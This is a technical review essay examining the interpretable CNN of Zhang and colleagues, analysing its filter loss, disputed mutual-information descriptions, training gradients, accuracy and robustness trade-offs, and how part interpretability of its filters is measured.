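Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks*, reuse the loss and write it as a sum of one contribution per image. In that form, an image's contribution depends on the other images only through $Z_T$ and $p(x)$, that is, through competition for the probability of each template. Two images with peaks in the same cell have to share a template. The loss therefore rewards a filter for putting its peaks in different places, but not for putting them on things that look alike.

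High mutual information indicates that each feature map has at most one strong peak, that the peaks are in varied places, and that maps without a peak are close to blank. The formula doesn't imply that the peaks are on the same object part, although the same 2018 paper claims that high mutual information "indicates a high probability that the filter f represents the same object part" in different images.

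However, a filter's peak can't be set separately for each image, because the filter applies the same weights at every position of every image. If the network represents the cats' heads in two images the same way, and their legs the same way, the filter has activation $h$ on both heads and $l$ on both pairs of legs. Its main peak can be on the head in image 1 only if $h > l$, and on the legs in image 2 only if $l > h$. Both conditions can't hold, so a filter with one peak per image must peak on the same part in both.

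The shared weights also explain how the loss can break up the kind of filter that Zhang and colleagues started from, which fires on both a cat's head and its legs. In any photograph that shows both, such a filter has two distant peaks, and the loss pushes it to suppress one of them. Because the same weights apply to every photograph, suppressing the response to the legs in one tends to suppress it in others.

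The classification loss also helps by pushing a filter's peaks towards something that cats have and other things don't, since a filter that fired at arbitrary places would be useless for recognising cats. The lower layers come from a network already trained on ImageNet, whose filters often respond to recognisable objects and parts before the filter loss has any effect.

The strength of this reply depends on how similar a part looks from one photograph to the next. The loss penalises a mixture of parts much less when they activate the filter in different images than when they activate it in the same one. For example, a filter could fire on the head of a perched bird and on the wing of a flying one. In VGG-16, a filter in the original top layer has a theoretical receptive field 196 pixels wide, so its activation can depend partly on the bird's posture. Or a filter could respond to heads and,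 more weakly, to feet, and have its only peak on the foot whenever a branch hides the head. Both filters would have one peak per image, so the loss would not penalise them for switching parts.

The classification loss would not necessarily rule out these filters either. In the single-category experiments, the network only had to tell one kind of animal from random other images, and a filter that fires on heads in some photographs and on wings in others is good evidence of a bird. This part of the reply is weaker still for the 2018 follow-up, which had no classification loss. Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct the features of an existing classifier, without using class labels.

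Researchers who look for object parts without part labels have tended to treat consistency as a separate goal. In *SCOPS*, Hung, Jampani and colleagues (2019) trained a network to divide objects of one category into parts, with a separate loss for each property they wanted. A concentration loss keeps each part compact within an image by penalising the squared distance of its pixels from the part's centre. An equivariance loss requires the parts to move with the image when it is shifted, rotated or rescaled. A semantic consistency loss encourages the network to place each part where a trained classifier's features are close to a vector shared across all images.

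Hung and colleagues then removed the losses one at a time and measured how well the centres of eight discovered parts predicted labelled landmarks in photographs of faces in varied positions. The average error was 15.0% of the distance between the eyes with all the losses, 21.9% without the concentration loss, 18.6% without equivariance and 28.5% without semantic consistency. They add that the parts had no semantic meaning without the semantic consistency loss. *Unsupervised Part Discovery from Contrastive Reconstruction* (2021) likewise lists visual consistency as a principle separate from equivariance and from distinctness between parts.

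The filter loss has a counterpart to SCOPS's concentration loss, but none to its semantic consistency loss. The comparison with SCOPS is only indirect evidence against the filter loss, though. SCOPS doesn't classify anything, so when Hung and colleagues removed the consistency loss, there was no classification objective to tie a part to what it looks like. The interpretable CNN has a classification objective, and its filters may have been fairly consistent before training with the filter loss began.

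## Does the method maximise information between the image and the filter?

Poeta and colleagues write that the interpretable CNN learns its concepts by "maximizing the mutual information between the image and the filter activations". The sentence appears in both their December 2023 preprint and the version published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2025. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) repeats it in nearly the same words. The repetition is weak confirmation, because Gabriele Ciravegna and Tania Cerquitelli co-wrote both papers.

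The filter loss relates a filter's feature maps to the templates and does not include the photograph's pixels. In the formula, the mutual information consists entirely of a constant and two entropies, one across categories and one across positions. Poeta and colleagues write that the loss "also" promotes low values of these entropies, but the loss has no other quantity to maximise.

The confusion may have started with the original papers. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues remarked in passing that a filter for a single part maximises the mutual information between the input image and the feature maps, and explained this as "forgetting" as much irrelevant information as possible. In the journal version, they gave the same explanation but wrote that such a filter minimises the mutual information. Forgetting lowers mutual information, so the earlier wording is probably a mistake. Both remarks are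 interpretations of what the trained filters do, unsupported by measurements, and neither describes the filter loss.

### Why the literal reading fails

Suppose that the loss did maximise the information between a photograph $V$ and the filter's feature map $X$. A trained filter is deterministic, meaning that the same photograph always produces the same map. Once we know the photograph, no uncertainty about the map remains, so $H(X \mid V) = 0$ and

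$$I(V;X) = H(X) - H(X \mid V) = H(X)$$

The information between the image and the filter is the entropy of the filter's maps. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) use the same identity for whole layers in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*. With $N$ equally likely photographs that all produce different maps, the entropy of the filter's maps is $\log N$, whatever the filter detects.

For the 11,788 Caltech birds, $\log_2 N$ is about 13.5 bits. A filter for beaks and a filter that fires on both beaks and feet would both reach this value, as long as neither gives two images the same 196 numbers. Training could not increase the information further, and the objective would be equal for the two filters.

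Different images sometimes produce the same map, because the ReLU step can set a whole map to zero. This is a further problem for the literal reading. Take 1,024 photographs, half of them of birds. A filter that produces a different map for every photograph has 10 bits of information about which photograph it is. A bird-part detector that produces a different map for each bird photograph, but all zeros for the other 512, has only $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 = 5.5$ bits. Maximising the information would therefore push filters to fire on everything, whereas Zhang and colleagues want them to stay inactive on other categories.

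The toy case with three training images also shows that the two quantities can differ. When all three maps have the same peak on the left, the filter loss and the information about the image are both 0 bits. If the peaks differ slightly, but too little to affect the fit with any template, the filter loss is still practically 0 bits. But the maps are now distinct, so the information about the image rises to its maximum of 1.585 bits.

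Perhaps such tiny differences shouldn't count, and the survey refers to a coarser measure. The coarsest measure records only whether the filter fires at all. The information is then the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome, which is largest, at 1 bit, when the filter fires on exactly half the photographs. A filter that fires only on the 20% of photographs with a visible beak would have 0.72 bits, while one that fires on the brighter half of the photographs would have 1 bit.

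"Minimises" doesn't describe the loss either. A filter carries zero information about the image, the least possible, when it produces the same map for every photograph, for example by never firing. Such a filter also has zero mutual information with the templates, which is the worst value the filter loss can take. The journal version's wording is right only in that making a filter blank on other categories reduces how much its maps reveal about the photograph.

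### A more charitable reading

The description is partly right if "image" means the identity of a training photograph. Each map in the formula comes from one photograph, so $p(x \mid T)$ amounts to a probability for each photograph. The loss has the same value whether $X$ stands for maps or photographs. Two photographs with identical maps have identical probabilities under every template, so telling them apart adds no information about the template.

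The templates do not depend on the filter, so "filter activations" is harder to defend as a name for them. The nearest equivalent would be to replace each feature map with its best-fitting template. The information between the photograph and this template is then the entropy of the best-fitting template, which is largest when each template is the best fit equally often. The filter loss also rewards a wide spread.

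This version omits the penalty for double peaks. If a filter fires strongly on the beak and slightly less strongly on a distant foot, the best template is still the one for the beak, so the choice of template carries as much information as it does for a filter that fires only on the beak. The survey's phrase therefore leaves out the main reason to expect the method to produce filters that each detect a single part.

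### What maximising input information produces

Some methods do maximise information about the input, following the infomax principle that Ralph Linsker proposed in 1988. In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) state the principle as choosing the representation that has the most mutual information with the input, possibly under structural constraints. The constraints matter because, for continuous inputs and an invertible representation, the information may be infinite, which leaves nothing to maximise. Tschannen and colleagues note that Bell and Sejnowski (1995) avoided this problem by maximising the entropy of the output instead.

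Two years later, Bell and Sejnowski applied their method to small patches of natural photographs, and the resulting filters responded to edges at particular positions and angles. Filters in a CNN's first layer typically respond to edges too, which are much simpler features than beaks. The result shows that a network can do well on an infomax objective without representing objects or parts. Their network had only one layer, so the result doesn't rule out finding parts with a deeper one.

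*Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization* (Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a deeper version, Deep InfoMax, which trains a CNN without labels. The network turns a photograph into a grid of $M \times M$ feature vectors and then condenses the grid into one summary vector. A second network, the discriminator, receives a summary vector and a grid and predicts whether they come from the same photograph. This is easier when the summary contains more information about its photograph, so the discriminator's success serves as an estimate of the mutual information. Training adjusts both networks to increase this estimate.

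Hjelm and colleagues found that maximising information about the whole image was often not enough to produce useful representations. A summary vector has limited capacity, and the network can fill it with anything that distinguishes one photograph from another, including noise in a few pixels. They therefore also tried a local objective, which averages over positions:

$$\max \; \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M^2} \hat I\big(C^{(i)};\,E\big)$$

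Here $C^{(i)}$ is the feature vector at position $i$, $E$ is the summary vector and $\hat I$ is the estimated information. Encoding the noise in one patch now raises only one term of the sum, so encoding what many patches share raises the objective more. The local objective gave better representations for classification, while the global one was more useful for reconstructing the image.

For a photograph of a sparrow, the local objective favours something like the species, which is visible in the plumage of the head, wing and tail. It would give a much smaller reward to a feature that describes only the beak. So even a successful infomax method favours a different kind of concept than the filter loss does.

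Tschannen and colleagues then questioned whether information explains the success of these methods at all. They split images of handwritten digits into a top and a bottom half, encoded each half with its own network, and trained the networks to maximise the estimated information between the two codes. They then tested how well a linear classifier could recognise the digit from the top half's code. In one experiment the encoders were invertible by design, so they lost no information, and the true information between the codes was the same for every setting of the weights. Accuracy still rose during training, so the improvement must have come from biases in the estimate.

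They then trained an invertible encoder of the same design to make the digits as hard as possible for a linear classifier to classify. Its accuracy fell well below the roughly 85% it reached on raw pixels, although the information was still at its maximum. Tschannen and colleagues compare this to compressing an image as a PNG file. The file contains everything in the picture, but a linear classifier would probably do badly on its raw bits. In other experiments, simple estimators led to better codes than flexible ones that came closer to the true information, and the choice of network architecture mattered more than the choice of estimator.

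These experiments did not involve filters for object parts, but the argument also applies to such filters. Whether a filter is readable depends entirely on how the code arranges its content, and mutual information is unaffected by that arrangement. If the filter loss does produce part detectors, it must be because of the shape of the templates and the way a filter shares its weights across positions. De Santis and colleagues similarly treat capturing the input as necessary but not sufficient for interpretable concepts in their own model.

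The survey's description of the interpretable CNN does fit another concept-based network it covers, CBM-AUC, which combines labelled concepts with extra unsupervised ones. According to Poeta and colleagues, CBM-AUC uses a discriminator to optimise the mutual information between the input and the unsupervised concepts. The description also fits SENN and BotCL, which appear next to the interpretable CNN in the survey, better than it fits the interpretable CNN. Both learn concepts by reconstructing the input from them, and Hjelm and colleagues point out that a low reconstruction error guarantees that a representation carries a certain amount of information about the input.

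### The information bottleneck

When Zhang and colleagues wrote about forgetting, they were referring to the information bottleneck, an idea that Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 2000. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives the objective, which in the notation used here is

$$\min \; I(V;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y)$$

where $Z$ is the network's internal representation, $Y$ is the class label and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. A good representation of a bird photograph keeps what identifies the species and discards the branch and the sky. The journal version's "minimises" fits this objective and the 2017 paper's "maximizes" contradicts it. In both versions, Zhang and colleagues also claim that their filters reduce the uncertainty about the class, which corresponds to the second term.

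*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* applies the idea by adding a penalty for input information to networks that predict labelled concepts, while CBM-AUC raises the information between the input and its unsupervised concepts. The filter loss follows neither principle.

Zhang and colleagues believe that the interpretable CNN discards irrelevant detail, but this is difficult to check, and researchers have argued for years about the same measurement in ordinary networks. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) reported that small networks train in two phases. A layer first gains information about the label, then, in a longer phase, loses information about the input. They called this loss compression and believed that it helps a network generalise to new data.

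The interpretable CNN uses ReLU. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) recounts that Saxe and colleagues (2018) found no compression phase in networks with ReLU. They suggested that compression comes from activation functions such as tanh, which flatten for large inputs and so squeeze different activations towards the same value.

The other main objection rules out a literal reading of the filter loss. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that it applies to deterministic networks with activation functions such as tanh or leaky ReLU (a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative values without removing them). In these networks, the information between the input and a layer is infinite if the input is continuous, and a constant that does not depend on the weights if the input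 is discrete. Either way, it can't fall during training. This result does not cover plain ReLU, which can give different inputs the same output, as with the blank maps above.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby observed compression by sorting activations into bins, so that nearby values counted as equal. The information estimate therefore depends on the bin width. With 1,024 photographs, very narrow bins give 10 bits and a single wide bin gives 0. Goldfeld and colleagues (2019) showed that such estimates mainly track geometric clustering, or how closely the activations for different inputs bunch together (*Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications*, 2026).

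A fall in a binned estimate is not evidence that the network has lost information in the strict sense, although clustering is a real property of a network and may well be worth measuring. Some work with ReLU has also found compression. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites Darlow and Storkey (2020), who observed it in a large network trained on ImageNet.

### Measurements from 2026

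Nothnagel and Geiger avoided the problem of infinite information by training 375 networks in which the measured neurons could only be on or off. The information is then finite, but estimating it takes a lot of data. They tested the standard estimate on 1,000 artificial samples and found that it was too low when each sample had more than about seven on-or-off values. With 20 fair coin flips per sample, the true entropy is 20 bits, but the estimate levelled off near $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits, because nearly every sample is unique and the estimate then reflects only the number of samples.

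They judge 10,000 images to be enough for a layer of about ten such neurons. Even if we recorded only whether each of the 196 entries in a feature map was zero, a standard estimate would probably reach the same upper limit, unless the filter produced very few distinct patterns.

Within the reliable range, most of the networks compressed, but compression was not consistently associated with higher accuracy. Nothnagel and Geiger calculated the rank correlation between accuracy and the information a layer retained about the input. It ranged from −0.76, where more compression went with higher accuracy, to 0.86, where it went with lower accuracy. They suggest that a layer can lose information either by discarding irrelevant detail or by becoming useless for the task. Low information between the image and an interpretable filter would therefore not show that the filter had discarded the irrelevant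 detail.

*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) instead measures only information about the label. A ReLU network divides its possible inputs into regions according to which neurons are active, and it acts as a linear function within each region. Counting how often each class falls in each region gives an estimate without bins. The estimate also fails when almost every image has its own region, because it then approaches the entropy of the labels whether or not the network has learned anything about the classes. Merging regions with similar linear functions helps, but it requires choosing how similar the functions must be.

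Spiridonov and colleagues abandoned mutual information and instead measured how well a linear decoder could reconstruct a convolutional layer's input from its output. They used input patches as wide as the layer's filters and calculated the share of the variance that the decoder recovered. In seven of the nine networks they tested, including AlexNet and VGG-16, this share fell from nearly 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last. By this measure, last-layer filters discard most of the detail even without a filter loss.

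However, the amount of information layers discard is a poor guide to what they have learned. Spiridonov and colleagues ran the same test on layers with random weights and found that training made a layer's input easier to recover in some networks and harder in others. The number of independent directions of variation in the patches per filter in the layer was a better predictor of how easily the input could be recovered. Applying this test to an interpretable CNN would show how much information its top layer discards, but a team would still have to look at where each filter fires to find out whether it detects a beak.

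## How is the network trained, and what does it give up?

Training an interpretable CNN is much like training an ordinary one, with two additions. A mask layer removes activations far from each filter's highest peak, and the filter loss adds its own gradient to that of the classification loss. Zhang and colleagues expected training this way to reduce accuracy slightly, and it did in networks that recognise one kind of animal, but not in networks that tell several kinds apart.

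### One training step

Take a VGG-16 network that is learning to distinguish six kinds of animal, and suppose the next photograph shows a bird. The lower layers compute their feature maps as usual. For each interpretable filter, the mask layer finds the cell with the highest activation and multiplies the feature map, cell by cell, by the template that peaks there:

$$\hat\mu = \arg\max_{ij}\, x_{ij}, \qquad x^{\text{masked}} = \max\big(x \circ T_{\hat\mu},\; 0\big)$$

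For example, a filter might have an activation of 100 at the beak, 60 in the cell next to it and 80 at the foot, nine steps away. In units of $\tau$, the template's values in these cells are 1, 0.71 and −1, so the activations after masking are 100, 43 and 0. The formula also multiplies them all by $\tau$, but the next layer's weights can make up for a constant factor. The later layers never receive the activation at the foot. If it had been 101, the mask would have kept the foot and removed the beak.

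The mask is always one of the positive templates, even when the photograph shows an animal that the filter should ignore, because choosing the negative template would require the class label, which is unavailable at test time. Zhang and colleagues apply the same masks in training and testing, so the mask layer is a permanent part of the network. The filter loss acts only during training.

The remaining layers turn the masked maps into class scores, and the classification loss compares these with the label. Backpropagation then calculates how each activation affects the losses. At an interpretable filter, the two gradients add up:

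$$\frac{\partial \text{Loss}}{\partial x_{ij}} = \lambda\,\frac{\partial \text{Loss}_f}{\partial x_{ij}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\partial L(\hat y_k, y_k^*)}{\partial x_{ij}}$$

Here $\text{Loss}_f$ is the filter loss, $\lambda$ is its weight, and $L$ compares the network's answer $\hat y_k$ for photograph $k$ with the correct label $y_k^*$. The mask sets the activation at the foot to zero, so a small change in that activation has no effect on the class scores. Its classification gradient is therefore zero, and only the filter loss acts on it directly.

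### Where the class labels come in

To compute the filter loss's gradient, the algorithm needs a target category for each filter. It picks the category whose images activate the filter most:

$$\hat c = \arg\max_c \; \operatorname{mean}_{I \in \mathbf{I}_c} \sum_{ij} x_{ij}$$

where $\mathbf{I}_c$ is the set of training images of category $c$. If a filter's activations add up to 500 on the average bird and 400 on the average cat, its target is birds. Nobody decides how many filters each category gets, and the rule doesn't guarantee every category a share.

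The target category determines which template a feature map should match. On a photograph of the target category, this template $\hat T$ is the one at the map's highest peak. On any other photograph, it is the negative template. The exact gradient is a sum over all templates, but the algorithm keeps only the term for $\hat T$:

$$\frac{\partial \text{Loss}_f}{\partial x_{ij}} \approx -\,\frac{p(\hat T)\,\hat t_{ij}\,e^{s}}{Z_{\hat T}}\Big\{ s - \log Z_{\hat T} - \log p(x) \Big\}, \qquad s = \sum_{ij} x_{ij}\,\hat t_{ij}$$

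The part in braces is simpler than it looks. Since $p(x \mid \hat T) = e^{s}/Z_{\hat T}$, its logarithm is $s - \log Z_{\hat T}$, and the braces contain $\log \frac{p(x \mid \hat T)}{p(x)}$, the same log ratio as in the formula for mutual information. The whole expression becomes

$$-\,p(\hat T)\;p(x \mid \hat T)\;\hat t_{ij}\,\log\frac{p(x \mid \hat T)}{p(x)}$$

Both versions of the paper omit the minus sign from this gradient in the main text but include it in their appendix derivations. Training moves against the gradient, so with the minus sign and a positive log ratio, a step raises the activations within three cells of the peak and lowers those further away. Without the sign, the same step would flatten the peak and strengthen any second peak far from it.

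The choice of $\hat T$ is the only place where the filter loss uses class labels.

Zhang and colleagues justify dropping the other templates by arguing that, after the early stages of training, $e^s$ is far larger for $\hat T$ than for any other template. The journal version adds that the prior of $\hat T$ is also far larger, which contradicts the uniform prior. The original argument is also weak for neighbouring cells. VGG-16's average peak of 948.9 scores 2.4 against its own template but would score 1.7 against a template one step away, so the exponentials differ only by a factor of two. This may not matter much, because neighbouring templates are similar and push most activations in the same direction.

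When the log ratio is negative, the training step pushes a feature map away from its template. Zhang and colleagues approximate $p(x)$ by an average over feature maps. For a full set of $N$ training images, this average is $1/N$ because the probabilities under each template add up to 1. The log ratio is therefore negative whenever a map's $e^s$ is below average for its template.

In the two-cell toy case, suppose images 1 and 2 both have a clean peak on the left, with $a\tau = 5$ and $a\tau = 2$, and image 3 is blank. Under the "left" template, the three maps have probabilities of 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006, compared with an average of 0.333. The step strengthens the peak in image 1 and weakens the equally clean peak in image 2.

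The same reversal can affect photographs of other categories. A map that is far from blank may fit the negative template worse than average, and the gradient then doesn't push it towards blank. This is an inference from the formula, but the activations Zhang and colleagues measured are consistent with it. In VGG-16 with separate yes-or-no outputs, the average peak on non-target categories rose from 12.9 without the filter loss to 81.5 with it. These peaks fell from 32% to 9% of those on the target category, so the filters became more selective only in relative terms.

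### The modified networks

Zhang and colleagues modified AlexNet, VGG-16, and the shallower VGG-M and VGG-S. In each network, they made all filters in the top convolutional layer interpretable and added another interpretable layer above it. The new layer has 256 filters in AlexNet and 512 in the others. Each new filter covers a 3 × 3 area of every map below it, so the layer adds about 2.4 million weights to a VGG network.

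The new layer and the final, fully connected layers started from fresh weights. All other layers started from ImageNet weights, and training then adjusted every layer. The ordinary networks used for comparison also started from ImageNet weights.

The weight of the filter loss depends on the activations themselves. In the conference paper it is

$$\lambda = 5\times10^{-6} \cdot \operatorname{mean}_{x}\,\max_{ij} x_{ij}$$

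An average peak of 40 gives a weight of 0.0002, and an average peak of 950 gives about 0.005. Stronger activations therefore increase the weight of a loss that already rewards them. In the journal version, the weight is also divided by the epoch number (an epoch is one pass through the training images), so the filter loss has most of its influence early in training. By the tenth epoch, its weight is a tenth of what it would otherwise be.

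### Accuracy

Zhang and colleagues compared accuracy on two kinds of task. In one, the network distinguishes one kind of animal from random other images, and in the other it distinguishes several kinds. The table gives results in percent for Pascal VOC Part, a collection of photographs of six kinds of animal with labelled parts.

| Network | One animal, ordinary | One animal, interpretable | Six animals, ordinary | Six animals, interpretable |
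|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 95.40 | 93.93 | not tested | not tested |
| VGG-M | 96.82 | 94.17 | 81.93 | 88.03 |
| VGG-S | 97.74 | 95.47 | 78.15 | 86.13 |
| VGG-16 | 98.66 | 95.39 | 89.71 | 91.60 |

With a single animal, the interpretable network was less accurate every time. The same was true on the Caltech birds and on a collection of 30 kinds of animal from ImageNet, with accuracy drops of 0.24 to 3.27 percentage points. The largest drop more than tripled VGG-16's error rate, from 1.34% to 4.61%.

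With six animals, accuracy rose instead. Zhang and colleagues suggest that giving filters a clear meaning in the early epochs may have made the later epochs easier, but they did not test this. Some of the gain may simply come from the 2.4 million weights in the extra convolutional layer, which the ordinary networks in this comparison lacked.

Accuracy also rose when the networks classified all 30 kinds of animal, for example from 96.73% to 97.99% with VGG-M. But these figures average 30 yes-or-no classifications per photograph, so a network that always output "no" would score 96.67%. The six-animal results in the table are more informative because the network must pick a single class for each photograph.

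Individual filters became better at recognising birds, though the network as a whole became worse. Zhang and colleagues classified images as birds or random other images from one filter's highest activation, using the threshold that worked best for that filter. In VGG-16, the average accuracy across filters rose from 72.1% to 82.4%, while the full network's accuracy on the same task fell from 98.91% to 96.51%. A plausible explanation is that interpretable filters overlap more in what they detect. If most of them detect the head, each is useful alone, but together they provide less independent evidence.

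### Filters tied to one class

Does it harm a network to tie each filter to one class? Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by changing how class-selective filters are during training. They averaged each filter's feature map into one number per image and defined a selectivity index:

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the filter's mean activation on the class that activates it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean activation on all other classes. A filter that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has an index of 0.5. A filter that fires only on cats has an index of 1, even if it fires on both their heads and their legs, so the index measures ties to classes and not to parts.

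Leavitt and Morcos then subtracted $\alpha$ times the average index from the classification loss. A positive $\alpha$ rewards selective filters and a negative one penalises them. For each setting, they trained 20 networks with different random starting weights. Their main network was ResNet18, a residual network with skip connections that add a layer's input to its output. They trained it to classify Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

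Without the extra term, the average index was 0.35 and accuracy was 51.57%. With $\alpha = -1$, the index fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. Even with an index of 0.12, the network was about as accurate as it was without the term. Raising the index reduced accuracy significantly even at the smallest value tried ($\alpha = 0.1$), and at $\alpha = 5$ accuracy was only about 25%.

A network similar to VGG-16 gave comparable results on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Leavitt and Morcos could cut its selectivity to a fifth and lose about half a percentage point of accuracy, while increasing selectivity also reduced accuracy. They ruled out some less interesting explanations for the effect of increasing selectivity. For example, rewarding selectivity left some filters in ResNet20, a smaller residual network, permanently inactive, but preventing this with a different activation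 function did not restore the accuracy.

These results suggest that a network doesn't need class-specific filters, and that forcing more selectivity than it would learn on its own is usually harmful. But Leavitt and Morcos mostly changed selectivity in all layers except the output, whereas the filter loss applies only to the top two convolutional layers. When they raised selectivity in just the last three layers, accuracy still fell immediately. Lowering it there raised ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point and reduced ResNet20's, so the top layers seem to need some selectivity.

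Later work supports this distinction between layers. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) switched off filters in ResNet-50 at different points in its training on ImageNet. Switching off the most class-selective filters did more damage than switching off random ones in the last of the network's four blocks, throughout training, but less damage in the earlier blocks once the network was fully trained.

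Ranadive and colleagues also penalised selectivity in the first three blocks. The penalty clearly reduced accuracy when applied from the start of training, but had little effect when it began after one epoch. Rewarding selectivity in those blocks during the early epochs did not help. This result is only weak evidence against Zhang and colleagues' explanation for the gain with six animals, because it concerns lower layers and a network trained from scratch.

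The number of classes probably matters too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in the journal version that when there are many classes, each gets only a few filters, and accuracy may suffer. In a layer of 512 filters, each class would get an average of about 85 filters with six classes, 17 with 30 classes (the most they tested), and half a filter with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

In *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried a more flexible arrangement that lets classes share filters. They added a table to the last convolutional layer, with a number between 0 and 1 for each pair of class and filter. In some epochs, they multiplied each filter's output by the number for the photograph's true class, which blocked filters assigned only to other classes. Training adjusted the table along with the network,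 with a penalty for assigning filters to too many classes. They removed the table for testing, so the network needed no labels at that stage.

Liang and colleagues found that tying filters to classes gave slightly higher accuracy than standard training on ten classes (91.92% compared with 91.69%) and on six kinds of animal (85.18% compared with 84.47%). On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 512 filters, accuracy was lower (67.84% compared with 69.76%). The three tests used different networks, so they don't isolate the effect of the number of classes, but they fit the idea that tying filters to classes doesn't reduce accuracy much when filters are plentiful.

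### Adversarial changes

An adversarial attack changes a photograph very slightly to make the network give the wrong answer. The smaller the change needed, the less robust the network. Zhang and colleagues attacked networks that distinguished the Caltech birds from random images, and measured the typical change per pixel. For VGG-M, the average was 0.00302 in the ordinary network and 0.00243 in the interpretable one, a reduction of 20%. The reduction was 13% for VGG-S and only 4% for VGG-16. All three differences are smaller than the reported spreads, which range from 0.0012 to 0.0015.

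Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that interpretable networks have less information to use because they rely on object parts and ignore textures. Class-specific filters are unlikely to be the cause, because Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, found that networks with more selective filters were harder to fool with adversarial changes. But selectivity made networks less robust to ordinary damage such as blur or noise. Reducing it in ResNet18 raised accuracy on damaged images from 13.5% to 17%. Zhang and colleagues did not report a test on damaged images, so it is unclear whether interpretable networks are also worse with blurred photographs.

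### Where the method does not apply

Because of the mask, the assumption of one object per photograph also matters in testing. If a photograph contains two sparrows, the mask removes a beak filter's response to the second beak before it reaches the later layers, unless the beaks are close together. This may do little harm for detecting whether a picture contains a bird, but it would be a problem for counting birds.

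The method also suits only high layers, because the simple patterns that low layers detect repeat across an object. Zhang and colleagues concede that even in high layers, the network is not suited to representing textures. That could be a serious drawback for identifying bird species, many of which differ mainly in their plumage. Their experiments on the Caltech birds do not test this, since the network only had to tell birds from random images. In the conference paper, they proposed developing separate filters for textures and for parts that several categories share.

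Finally, Zhang and colleagues did not test residual networks, although these were already widely used by 2017. Because of their skip connections, a single feature map can contain the patterns of several filters, so a loss that requires one peak per map no longer applies to one filter at a time. Only later filter losses extended the approach to such networks.

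## Do the filters settle on object parts, and is the information loss the cause?

Zhang and colleagues reported in 2017 that the filters of an interpretable CNN overlap labelled animal parts more often than ordinary filters do, and that their activation peaks stay at more consistent distances from those parts. But their comparison changed three things at once, adding a convolutional layer, a mask layer and the filter loss to the ordinary networks. For some of the tests, the journal version adds these changes one at a time. In the top layer, the extra layer and the mask produce almost all of the improvement in peak positions, and the loss adds almost nothing. In the layer below, the loss has a modest effect.

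### The photographs and their labels

All of the tests use animals, whose parts are hard to locate because animals bend and turn. ILSVRC Animal-Part covers 30 kinds of animal from ImageNet, with boxes around their heads and legs. The Caltech bird photographs, which count as a single category, have a labelled point for each part. VOC Part covers six kinds, with the exact outline of each part. For most of the results, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate network for each of these 37 categories to tell that animal from random other images.

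### Overlap with labelled parts

Part interpretability measures how often a filter's active region overlaps a labelled part. It adapts a score that David Bau and colleagues introduced in *Network Dissection* (2017). They gave each filter a threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceeded, counting every position in every image. In a 14 × 14 feature map, that is about one cell per image on average. They then enlarged the feature maps to the size of the images and compared the region above the threshold with the labelled regions for each concept in a large collection called Broden:

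$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_I |M_k(I)\cap L_c(I)|}{\sum_I |M_k(I)\cup L_c(I)|}$$

Here $M_k(I)$ is the active region of filter $k$ in image $I$, and $L_c(I)$ is the region labelled with concept $c$. IoU (intersection over union) is 1 if the two regions always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. A filter counted as a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept exceeded 0.04.

Zhang and colleagues calculated the overlap separately for each photograph and raised the bar to 0.2. A filter's score for part $k$ is the share of photographs showing that part in which the overlap is large enough, and only its best part counts:

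$$P_{f,k} = \operatorname{mean}_{I\,\text{with part}\,k}\;\mathbf{1}\big(\text{IoU}^I_{f,k} > 0.2\big), \qquad P_f = \max_k P_{f,k}$$

For example, a filter that overlaps the head sufficiently in 70% of bird photographs and the torso in 40% scores 0.7. A network's part interpretability is the average score of all filters in its top layer.

The parts are fairly coarse, because Zhang and colleagues merged many of VOC Part's labels. A bird has only four parts: a head (including the beak and eyes), a torso (including the neck and wings), legs and a tail. A filter that fires precisely on beaks could therefore fail because it overlaps too little of the whole head.

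To clear a bar of 0.2, an active region and a part of the same size must share about a third of their area. With a bar of 0.04, about 8% is enough. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the lower bar as surprisingly low and unexplained, and adds that only a small fraction of filters exceeded it even in the network with the best results. Bau and colleagues defended their choice of 0.04 by noting that their qualitative results did not depend on the exact threshold. Zhang and colleagues call their bar of 0.2 stricter, but concede in the journal version that it is still relatively loose. A filter that fires on the entire bird would pass as a torso detector whenever the torso fills more than a fifth of the active region. It could also pass as a head detector in the same photograph, with no penalty for matching both.

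On VOC Part, the average score rose from 0.495 to 0.770 for VGG-16, from 0.357 to 0.708 for VGG-M and from 0.348 to 0.654 for AlexNet. VGG-S improved least, from 0.257 to 0.390, and its score for sheep fell slightly. Networks that classified all six animals also improved. However, the task itself made a large difference, since an ordinary VGG-16 trained on all six animals scored 0.710 to 0.723, close to the 0.770 of the interpretable VGG-16 trained on one animal at a time.

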